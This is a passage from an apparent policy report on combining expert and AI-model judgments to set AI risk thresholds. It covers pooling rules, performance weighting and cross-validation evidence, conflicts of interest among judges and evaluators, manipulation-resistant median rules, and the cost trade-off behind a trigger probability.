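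### Formulas for combining the same answers

The institute also has to choose a formula. With equal weights, four common ones give these results for estimates of 2%, 10% and 30%.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Average the probabilities | 14% |
| Logarithmic pool | Average the logarithms of the odds, then convert back | 9% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 10% |
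| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers, then average the rest | 10% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three judges' odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.429. Averaging their logarithms amounts to taking the cube root of their product, which gives odds of 0.099, or a probability of 9%. Only the linear pool gives a risk above the limit.

A judge who is almost certain that nothing will happen strongly influences a logarithmic pool. If the first judge had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the linear pool would have fallen only from 14% to 13.3%, but the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 9% to 1.7%. The linear pool suits a threshold better because no single judge can cancel the others' warnings. It is also justified if the institute thinks each judge is equally likely to be right, because the chance of dangerous help is then the average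 of their figures.

Medians and trimmed means protect against careless or extreme answers. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with equal weights and using a trimmed mean when there are forecasts from five or more methods. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) cites evidence that trimming reduces the risk of large errors. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of the first thirty forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament was generally more accurate than the mean.

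Tournaments draw large crowds of volunteers, some of whom will have misread the question. On a panel of nine specialists who have discussed their reasons, however, the highest estimate may come from the only person who has noticed a route to harm, and the median would not reflect how high that estimate is. An institute should use the linear pool for its estimate and publish the median beside it, so that readers can see how much one judge affects the result.

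### Why averaging ranges goes wrong

When judges give quantiles, the easiest method is to average everyone's 5% quantiles, then everyone's 95% quantiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, illustrate the problem using two judges, one with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and the other with a range of 10 to 11. Averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either judge's, yet both judges think the truth almost certainly lies outside it. A linear pool instead puts about half the probability near each judge's range.

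Suppose these are percentage points of uplift and the limit is 10. The averaged range suggests that the model is safely below the limit, while the linear pool gives a nearly 50% chance that it is above it.

Organisers who use the IDEA protocol often average ranges in this way. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues reanalysed Great Barrier Reef predictions that Hemming's team had collected with IDEA from 58 participants in eight groups. For the typical group, averaged 90% ranges contained the true value 77% of the time, against 85% for linear pools. In another comparison, reproduced in Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 expert panels. An institute can still use IDEA, but it should turn each judge's range into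 a probability distribution and then combine the distributions.

Pooling distributions helps even when the institute wants only a single number. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the equally weighted linear pool was close to 200. Over 570 such predictions, Cooke and his co-authors found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from an equally weighted pool and 1.65 times the error from a performance-weighted pool. The error from equal weights was therefore about 13% larger than the error from performance weights (1.65/1.46 = 1.13). Most of the improvement came from pooling full distributions, which needs no seed questions.

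### Testing the weights on new questions

Almost any weighting scheme does well on the questions used to set its weights. Tested that way, Colson and Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 panels. A fairer test would use other questions, but the questions that panels are convened to answer are seldom resolved in time.

Cross-validation avoids this problem by splitting the seed questions. If a panel has ten, the researchers calculate the weights from eight, use them to combine the judges' distributions for the other two, and score the result. They score an equally weighted pool on the same two questions, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing eight from ten. For each panel, they divide the performance-weighted pool's average score by the equally weighted pool's. The score is calibration multiplied by informativeness, as for individual judges.

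Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels. If the two schemes were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. The ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score ranged from 0.44, for a panel on surgical procedures, to 7.5, for one on mistakes by flight crews. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights scored higher in 42, and the geometric mean of the ratios was 1.63. With a geometric mean, a panel where performance weighting doubles the score and one where it halves the score cancel out.

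The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. Performance weighting lowered the mean calibration score by a fifth, from 0.54 with equal weights to 0.43, but roughly doubled informativeness, which corresponds to a 90% range about half as wide. The product of these two changes, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, is close to the reported ratio.

Most experts are overconfident, but about different values, so pooling them with equal weights spreads the probability out and produces wide, well-calibrated ranges. Performance weights remove many of these experts, which narrows the ranges somewhat.

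Cooke and colleagues' method seems to lose some calibration in gaining informativeness, although they say it doesn't. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated judges answering five questions. A perfectly calibrated judge averaged a score of 0.50, and one whose 90% ranges contained the true value only 80% of the time averaged 0.41. The comparison is rough because the cross-validation usually scored only two or three questions at a time, but a score of 0.43 looks like mild overconfidence. With so few test questions, the combined score also penalizes a pool relatively little for overconfidence, while giving it full credit for narrow ranges. An institute worried about rare disasters may prefer a range that is too wide to one that is too narrow, and the combined score doesn't reflect that preference.

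### Clemen's test and its bias

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, asked whether performance weights still beat equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 panels, which is not statistically significant. Clemen also asked whether the scoring gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question.

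Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that removing one question tilts the weights against whoever answered it well. He later illustrated this with a coin. One judge gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and their pooled forecast for heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses include an extra head, so the first judge gets four times the weight of the second. The pooled forecast for heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail that was removed. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. When each of the ten tosses is removed and predicted in turn, the pool gives the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that equal weights would, even though the two judges did equally well.

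Cooke split the seed questions from 13 panels into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He was right about the bias in Clemen's test, but an unbiased version might still not have favoured performance weights in Clemen's 14 panels.

### Real skill and noisy weights

Cooke's shuffling test, described earlier, found that experts in most panels differ by more than chance would explain. In a version of the test run on the 49 panels, 20 had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their own shuffled versions. Chance alone would have produced two or three such panels.

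Cooke and colleagues take this as evidence against equal weights, arguing that if equal weights were at least as good, the differences between experts would have to be luck. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill while ten questions measure it so poorly that the weights do more harm than good. Economists have known of a similar problem for decades, called the forecast combination puzzle. Simple averages often beat weights that should be better in theory, because researchers have to estimate the weights from limited data. In one reanalysis of US presidential election forecasts, Graefe found that a statistical method for weighting the forecasting models had 31% more error than their simple average.

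The shuffled panels also reproduced the scores of the worst real experts less well than those of the best. Very bad scores therefore seem to be a more reliable sign of lasting weakness than very good scores are of lasting skill. This favours using seed questions to remove the worst judges rather than to rank the good ones.

### The critics' case

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because a valid measure of expertise is so hard to build. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that they had ignored the extensive public data on how experts performed. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter. They have a point, since the panels that produced the data were working studies that weren't designed to compare weighting schemes. But ignoring the panels would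 mean discarding most of the available evidence.

The small number of seed questions also makes the weights unreliable. In Cooke's 2013 simulations, an overconfident judge whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true values gets a higher calibration score than a perfectly calibrated judge 24% of the time with five questions and 14% with ten. One panel on the spread of airborne pollution used 23 seed questions and gave one expert 77% of the weight. Removing a single question could cut this to 41% or raise it to 100%.

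The weights are even less reliable when the seed questions are related. Calleo examined 45 published panels, assuming that their seed questions provided only half to four-fifths as much information as the same number of unrelated questions. Correcting for this would move more than 5% of the weight in 29% to 44% of the panels. In his simulations, performance weights beat equal weights when they were set without a search for the best cut-off, but gained little or nothing with the search.

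Cooke also has a stake in the answer, because he helped invent the method and he and his collaborators ran the largest tests of it. Their choice of how many seeds to use for the weights affects the result. In 2013 Cooke recommended using fewer than half and keeping at least eight for the test, but in 2017 he and Colson proposed a new measure that uses 80%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels with 80% of the seeds, but would have done so in only 19 with 20%, which is not statistically significant. Colson and Cooke give a good reason for the change, which is that weights calculated from most of the seeds are steadier and closer to the ones a real study would use.

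The later panels are some evidence against the suspicion that the researchers picked a measure that flattered performance weights. Performance weights lost in seven of the first 33 panels and in seven of the full 49, which include those 33. Unless some of the earlier results changed, performance weights won in all 16 added panels, on a measure the researchers had chosen before analysing them. That is stronger evidence than the total of 42 wins out of 49 because the added panels are a fresh test.

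Cooke's data are public, and outsiders who used them have had mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights across 28 panels, but later found no significant difference across 40. They used the biased method of removing one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke say that some of Lin and Cheng's scores don't match those from the standard software.

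Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to people Cooke hadn't questioned. The typical group had a combined score of 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with two versions of performance weights that search for the best cut-off. Calibration was the same, at 0.36, and the gain again came from informativeness. But in some groups, the best guesses from these weights were less accurate than the median participant's. Hemming's team also scored the pools on the same 13 questions that set the weights, which probably exaggerated this modest advantage. They conclude that nobody can assume weighting will help.

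### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting tournaments avoid the shortage of seed questions, since participants may answer a hundred or more. David Budescu and Eva Chen took data from 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, and scored each person by how much her forecasts improved the crowd's average. Suppose three people give an event chances of 80%, 60% and 10%, and it happens. The average is 50%, with a squared error of 0.25. Without the third person, the average would be 70%, with an error of 0.09. She raised the error by 0.16, so her contribution is −0.16. The first person's is +0.17 and the second's is +0.05. Budescu and Chen averaged each person's contributions over past questions, dropped everyone whose average was negative and weighted the rest by their averages. This was more accurate than both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy.

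Contribution weights have an advantage for panels whose members make similar errors. A judge who is accurate but always agrees with nine colleagues adds little to the crowd's accuracy, so she gets little weight. The method needs many questions that every judge has answered, which few threshold panels will have.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues used 261 events in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to compare polls of forecasters with prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. The markets were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. The polls were more accurate once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the combined probability away from 50%. The result supports using these adjustments together but doesn't show how much weighting by past accuracy contributed. Selecting superforecasters is a cruder form of weighting.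 Colson and Cooke point out that it in effect gives zero weight to 98% of the tournament's participants.

Pushing the combined probability away from 50% is called extremizing. It makes sense when judges hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two judges both start at 50%, and separate evidence moves each of them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and reach 84%. A common formula replaces a combined probability p with

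p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is greater than 1. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses a = 1.5, a value from earlier tournament research. This turns 70% into 78%.

An institute shouldn't apply the formula to estimates of catastrophe. With a = 1.5, it would turn the three judges' 14% into 6%, below the limit, and an estimate of 1% into 0.1%. Judges who have read the same briefing don't hold separate evidence, so their average needs much less correction, if any. Researchers also choose the value of a from questions that are resolved within months, which give no basis for deciding how far to adjust a one-in-a-hundred risk of disaster.

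### Weighting AI judges

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* set the weights for its panels of AI models using a fifth of the questions in each academic subject, then tested those weights on the rest. A model's weight depends on how much probability it gave to the right answers, and falls sharply when the model is confidently wrong.

On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, the combined answers of three leading models were right 86.0% of the time with equal weights and 88.0% with performance weights. Adding four other models of varying quality lowered accuracy to 83.8% with equal weights and 87.8% with performance weights. The best single model in this larger group scored 88.0%. Weighting therefore mostly prevented the loss in accuracy from adding weaker models, so an institute that chooses its models well has less to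 gain from it. These questions have settled answers, so the results don't show whether weighting would help models estimate the risk of an attack.

### Carp in Lake Erie and melting ice sheets

The fisheries specialists in the carp study estimated what would happen if bighead and silver carp, invasive fish that have spread through rivers in the central United States, became established in Lake Erie. On their 15 seed questions, the performance-weighted pool had a combined score of 0.65 and the equally weighted pool 0.09. The advantage shrank in cross-validation, but performance weights still scored about twice as high. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues, 2014) reports that performance weights still did better on both calibration and informativeness. Weights based on only two seeds beat equal weights in 101 of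 105 cases when Cooke scored them on all 15.

The study suited performance weights because its seed questions required much the same knowledge as the questions about carp, and the specialists' scores differed enormously. But one specialist received all the weight, so the panel's final answer was that person's alone.

Performance weighting has had less success with judgments about ice sheets. An early panel of ten scientists answered 11 seed questions. On the same questions that had set the weights, the performance-weighted pool scored 0.62 and the equally weighted pool 0.25, which made performance weighting look better. In cross-validation, however, it did worse than equal weighting, with a ratio of 0.88.

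Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used performance weights again in a larger study, published in 2019. For 5°C of warming, their panel's median estimate of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2100 was 51 centimetres, with a 95% quantile of 178 centimetres. Cooke and colleagues tested how stable the weights were, using data from 20 of the experts and 16 seed questions, by recalculating them for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%.

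Someone planning a sea wall needs the upper figure, 178, more than the 51, and weights affect the upper end of a range most. An institute setting an AI threshold may also need to know how bad the harm could plausibly be. If a different choice of three seed questions could let another expert determine the panel's answer, the institute should at least publish the upper end under both equal and accuracy-based weighting.

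Judges sometimes disagree because they hold rival theories, for example about whether tall ice cliffs collapse. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some of Bolger and Rowe's doubts about seed questions but rejects the idea that policymakers need a single combined answer. If half of a panel thinks that a lack of laboratory skill will stop nearly all attackers and the other half thinks AI has removed that obstacle, the average will be wrong whichever half is right. The institute should show what each theory implies for the threshold before it combines the judgments.

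### Choosing a scheme

Equal weights in a linear pool are the better choice when there are fewer than about ten seed questions, when the seed questions don't resemble the real ones (as with rare catastrophes), or when nobody on the panel is well calibrated. The drawback is a wider range, though that may accurately reflect what the panel knows.

Performance weights are worth using when there are 15 or more close seeds and at least one judge does well on them. In the 49 panels, the average ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was below. The safest version is the one suggested earlier, which gives equal weight to everyone above a fixed cut-off. Nobody has tested this rule on the 49 panels, but it fits the evidence that seeds are more useful for identifying bad judges than for ranking good ones.

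Contribution weights become practical with a hundred or more shared questions, as in a tournament or a panel of AI models. A median is useful for a large open survey whose organisers can't check each answer. Averaging quantiles is not advisable in any setting.

Before using performance weights, an institute can also cross-validate them on its own panel. Colson and Cooke suggest falling back on equal weights if performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them. With 15 seed questions this test is noisy, but it would have flagged the early ice-sheet panel. The institute should write down how it will choose between the two schemes before it sees the judges' estimates. Otherwise, someone who knows that one scheme gives 14% and the other 5% can determine the threshold decision by choosing the weights.

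## Judges with a stake in the answer

Judges can move a threshold by giving estimates that serve their own interests, just as whoever sets the weights can move it by choosing them after seeing the estimates. Suppose the threshold is a score on a test of dangerous skills, above which a developer must add safeguards. A high threshold saves the developer money. A rival with a weaker model may gain from a low one, because the leader would have to add safeguards first. Campaigners may want a low threshold to advance their cause, and contractors who sell safety tests or monitoring may want one because it brings them customers.

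A job title doesn't always show which way someone leans. A developer that has already paid for strong safeguards may favour a low threshold so that its competitors have to pay for them too. An outside evaluator may lean towards the developers, who decide whether to invite it back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company he is assessing, and fears that he will lose both the job and future evaluations if his report is critical.

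### How interest gets in

Organisers can bias a panel by choosing whom to invite, but people also choose whether to take part. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 American forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. 140 would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, 42 would work for none of them, and 18 would refuse only the prosecution. Nobody would refuse only the defence. The 18 were more opposed to the death penalty than the 140 who would work for anyone. An institute that calls for volunteers may likewise attract people who already think that AI companies are reckless or that the danger is exaggerated.

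The choice of scenarios matters as much. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model covers only the scenarios its builders picked, so its total may be closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. The earlier biological example counted attacks by novices but not by trained biologists. A developer can lower the estimated risk by including fewer scenarios, even if the judges' estimates stay the same.

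Developers also control much of the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not see dangers that arose earlier, during training or internal use. Even honest judges can underestimate the risk if they receive only the final results.

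### How far employers and funders shift estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the high figures and the managers gave the low ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

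| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, about one for every 68 missions. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

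The manufacturer's engineers were 33 times as optimistic as the engineers at Marshall, so technical training did not prevent optimism in everyone. But the managers may have been optimistic because they knew less, so Feynman's figures can't show whether their stake in the answer influenced them. Feynman also described how officials relaxed the definition of failure. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

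*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the employer. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on standard risk scales, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution's experts gave higher risk scores. Neal reports that the gap reached 0.85 standard deviations on some measures. With a gap that size, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The experts were experienced, used well-researched instruments, and had no shares or bonus at stake.

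Changing who pays can undo much of the bias. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The rules already barred an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who cheated could lose their licences. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system, and its auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a technical agency recheck a fifth of their readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accuracy.

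False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and these plants then cut their pollution. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful about the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. But Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so they couldn't tell which one mattered most.

Evidence from medicine points the same way but is harder to interpret. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry alone had funded, compared with 80% of those it had co-funded. Companies may pay the whole cost of trials they expect to succeed, which would produce a gap even if the results were unbiased.

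### Why rewarding accuracy isn't enough

A scoring rule is called proper if a judge expects her best score when she reports what she believes. Squared error has this property only if the judge cares about nothing except her score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if rain is too likely. If the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

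The same thing can happen with a threshold. Suppose an institute relies on one judge and requires safeguards if she puts the chance of dangerous help above 12%. It pays her $10,000, minus $10,000 times her squared error. She believes the chance is 14%. Reporting 12% instead would raise her expected squared error by (0.14 − 0.12)² = 0.0004, so the lie would cost her $4 on average. If she owns shares in the developer and safeguards would cost her more than $4, she does better by lying.

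Boutilier proposes compensating the judge for what the decision costs her. If safeguards would cost her $5,000, the institute pays her an extra $5,000 whenever it requires them, so her gain depends only on her accuracy. This works when the institute knows her interests. If it knows them only roughly, the method can limit the distortion but not remove it. No institute could compensate the owners of a large AI company this way, and nobody can score an estimate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

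Seed questions don't solve the problem either. Their answers have no effect on the threshold, so a judge with a stake can answer them honestly, earn a large weight, and then skew her answer to the question that does affect it.

### Why the median is harder to move

The formula for combining answers can reduce the temptation. Suppose five people who have heard the same evidence propose thresholds of 40, 50, 55, 60 and 90 on a 100-point test.

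| What the judges report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five report the line they want | 59 | 55 |
| The judge who wants 60 reports 65 | 60 | 55 |
| The judge who wants 40 reports 0 | 51 | 55 |
| The judge who wants 90 reports 100 | 61 | 55 |

If the panel uses the mean, the judge who wants 60 can get it by adding five points to her answer. If it uses the median, she has no reason to lie, because any answer of 55 or more leaves the result unchanged and a lower answer would move it away from what she wants.

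If all five judges try to manipulate the mean, their answers spread to the ends of the scale. Once they report 0, 0, 75, 100 and 100, none of them has a reason to change their answer. The mean is 55, the same as the median of their honest answers, but the institute has no record of what most of them thought.

Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) showed that if each judge reports only her favourite option and the institute uses the median, no judge can get a result she prefers by misreporting, provided preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie on a single line, and each judge has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side. Without some restriction on preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, with three or more possible results, the only rule that prevents judges from gaining by misreporting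 is to let one person decide.

Moulin also identified every other rule under which judges can't gain by misreporting, all judges are treated equally, and no other line would suit some judges better and none worse. Each rule takes the median of the judges' answers and some fixed extra ballots, which must be fewer than the judges. An institute can use the extra ballots to build in caution. With five judges, it could add three ballots at 0 and one at 100. The median of all nine is then 50, the second-lowest of the judges' answers. The earlier rule that four-fifths of a panel must accept a risk works in the same way, so judges can't gain by misreporting under it either.

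*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that these medians also resist manipulation by groups who coordinate their answers. But they can't protect against a packed panel. If two more people who want 90 join the original five, the median rises from 55 to 60 without anyone lying. They also can't correct for a judge whose employer has already changed her sincere beliefs, as seems to have happened to the forensic experts.

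The conditions can fail too. A campaigner might want a threshold of 40 but prefer 90 to 55, because she expects the public to reject an absurdly high threshold but accept a mediocre one. Her preferences then have two peaks, which may give her a reason to misreport them. If an institute negotiates biological and cyber thresholds as a package, judges can trade one against the other, and Moulin warned that his result doesn't extend easily to two dimensions.

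*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends the idea to probability distributions. In one of its methods, for an odd number of judges, the institute takes the median, at each possible level of harm, of the judges' probabilities that the true level is no higher. No judge can then misreport to pull the combined probability of crossing any level towards her own view. In the earlier three-judge example, the judge who said 30% could raise the equally weighted pool from 14% to 34% by saying 90%, but the median would stay at 10%.

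The linear pool still suits judges with nothing to gain, because a lone high estimate from one of them may be a real warning. The institute should therefore keep people with a stake out of the pool. If it can't, a large gap between the pool and the median is a reason to check the extreme answers before using either figure.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most useful safeguard is to let developers supply evidence but not vote. Drug regulation works roughly this way, with companies running trials and a regulator deciding whether the drug is safe enough. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that AI should not be exempt from the principle that companies with a vested interest face outside scrutiny. Companies may cooperate less if they have no vote, but an institute can still ask their staff for estimates and publish them separately. It should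 treat rivals, campaigners and contractors the same way.

Disclosing interests takes little effort, but its usefulness depends on which interests the form covers. *AEF-1*, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, sets conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman complains that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces the career of Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight. Hedley once advised OpenAI and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, whose surveys supply much of the evidence on how well people forecast AI. Readers should know about such a tie, even though it doesn't make the surveys wrong.

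Excluding everyone who has ever had a connection with a developer would leave few people to ask, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers it impractical and undesirable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts own shares in AI companies. It recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that others on the team disclose theirs. A threshold panel could adapt this by barring shareholders in any affected company from the pool and requiring disclosure from everyone who supplies evidence.

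Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest to identify. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to find and contain. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. An institute can't exclude everyone with convictions about AI, but it can avoid drawing a whole panel from one movement or one funder's grantees.

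Representatives of affected people need the same checks. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings of committees that advise the US drug regulator. In 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group funded by drug companies. In 11%, the funders included the maker of the drug under review. These ties often went undisclosed at the meetings. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties changed any votes.

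An independent facilitator can stop an interested party from controlling the questions and scenarios. The Gujarat experiment suggests paying facilitators from a central fund and assigning them at random from a qualified pool. This costs money, and a facilitator from outside the field may not notice when a technical question favours one side. It would help to let anyone propose a scenario and to publish the reasons for leaving any out.

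Publishing the estimates without names protects a judge from pressure by her employer, but it also hides whether the most extreme answer came from someone with a stake. The institute can attach each judge's type of interest to her estimate. On a panel of nine, however, that may be enough to identify her.

Readers can judge a group's influence if the institute publishes the result with and without that group's judgments. If the judge who wanted 90 in the example works for a developer, removing her lowers the mean from 59 to 51.25 and the median from 55 to 52.5. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* separates the votes of a Japanese panel on gout treatment into those of eight members with conflicts of interest and those of 18 without. On one question, three of the eight voted for the firmest recommendation against using drugs, compared with two of the 18. Members with conflicts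 were, if anything, more sceptical of the drugs. Such comparisons can dispel suspicion about a group as well as confirm it, but with only eight people, one or two votes can change the finding.

### Dividing the work

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues described in September 2026 also wanted to separate supporting a developer from auditing it, so that a company that helped build the developer's safeguards wouldn't later judge whether they work. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly says in its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The Forum also wants companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another and with company staff.

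The rule is hard to follow in a small field. Apollo Research evaluates frontier models and also sells a monitoring product called Watcher, so it may gain if its evaluations persuade people that AI needs monitoring. Nothing suggests this has affected its findings, and an institute that barred every organisation with something to sell would lose some of the most experienced testers.

Some workshop participants proposed that developers build the first version of a risk model, since they know their systems best and should bear the cost. Outside evaluators would then challenge or extend it using independent information. This arrangement saves work, but the developer's draft may anchor the judgment of everyone who reads it. When setting a threshold, the institute should have a second team list routes to harm before that team sees the developer's version.

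Developers may also hesitate to reveal a danger they haven't fixed, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose in good faith. They also proposed sharing general findings widely and giving dangerous details only to trusted technical bodies. The public then couldn't check part of the reasoning, so the institute would need reviewers with access to the restricted material and no stake in the outcome.

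Participants considered the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the work of many independent research groups, as a template for the body that brings competing risk models together. Jackson and colleagues say that the IPCC's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. If an AI panel needed every company or government to agree, the most reluctant one could veto the estimate. The panel could avoid this by publishing the range of models without requiring consensus. A smaller body could work faster, but outsiders might trust it less and companies might share less information with it.

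### What excluding developers would lose

Experts in the 2024 survey strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds, and nobody has published a separate score for developers' accuracy. Together these are good reasons to leave developers' estimates out of the pool, but not to exclude developers from the discussion. Only they know how a model behaved during training, which tests their staff abandoned and how much better the model might do with another month of work.

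Outside evaluators can't yet replace that knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. Even employee-level access would be at the company's invitation, and the company could withdraw it.

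An institute should therefore question developers' staff closely, have outsiders check what they say, and keep their estimates out of the combined figure. It should also penalize developers for withholding information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report that they have too little evidence, so that a company can't pass this way. In the earlier uplift trial, the best estimate was 7 points, below the limit of 10, but the interval extended to 15. If a developer refuses access that would narrow the interval, the institute can use 15 and require safeguards, which gives a developer that believes its model is safe a reason to open its records.

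## Turning the combined judgment into a threshold

Once the institute has combined its judges' answers, it has an estimate for each capability level of the probability that the risk would exceed what society tolerates. It still has to decide how high that probability can go before it acts.

A threshold can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm imposes safeguards on a model whose risk was tolerable. The resulting loss, F, includes the delay and the help that users no longer get. A miss leaves a model without safeguards when its risk was too high. The resulting loss, M, is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented.

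Let p be the probability that the risk exceeds the tolerated level. If the institute acts, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Of ten cases at exactly that probability, on average nine would be false alarms and one a real danger, so acting on all ten would do as much harm as it prevented.

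The tolerance sets how much risk is too much, and the ratio of F to M determines how sure the institute must be that a model's risk exceeds the tolerance. Both depend on values, so the public body that sets the tolerance should also set the ratio.

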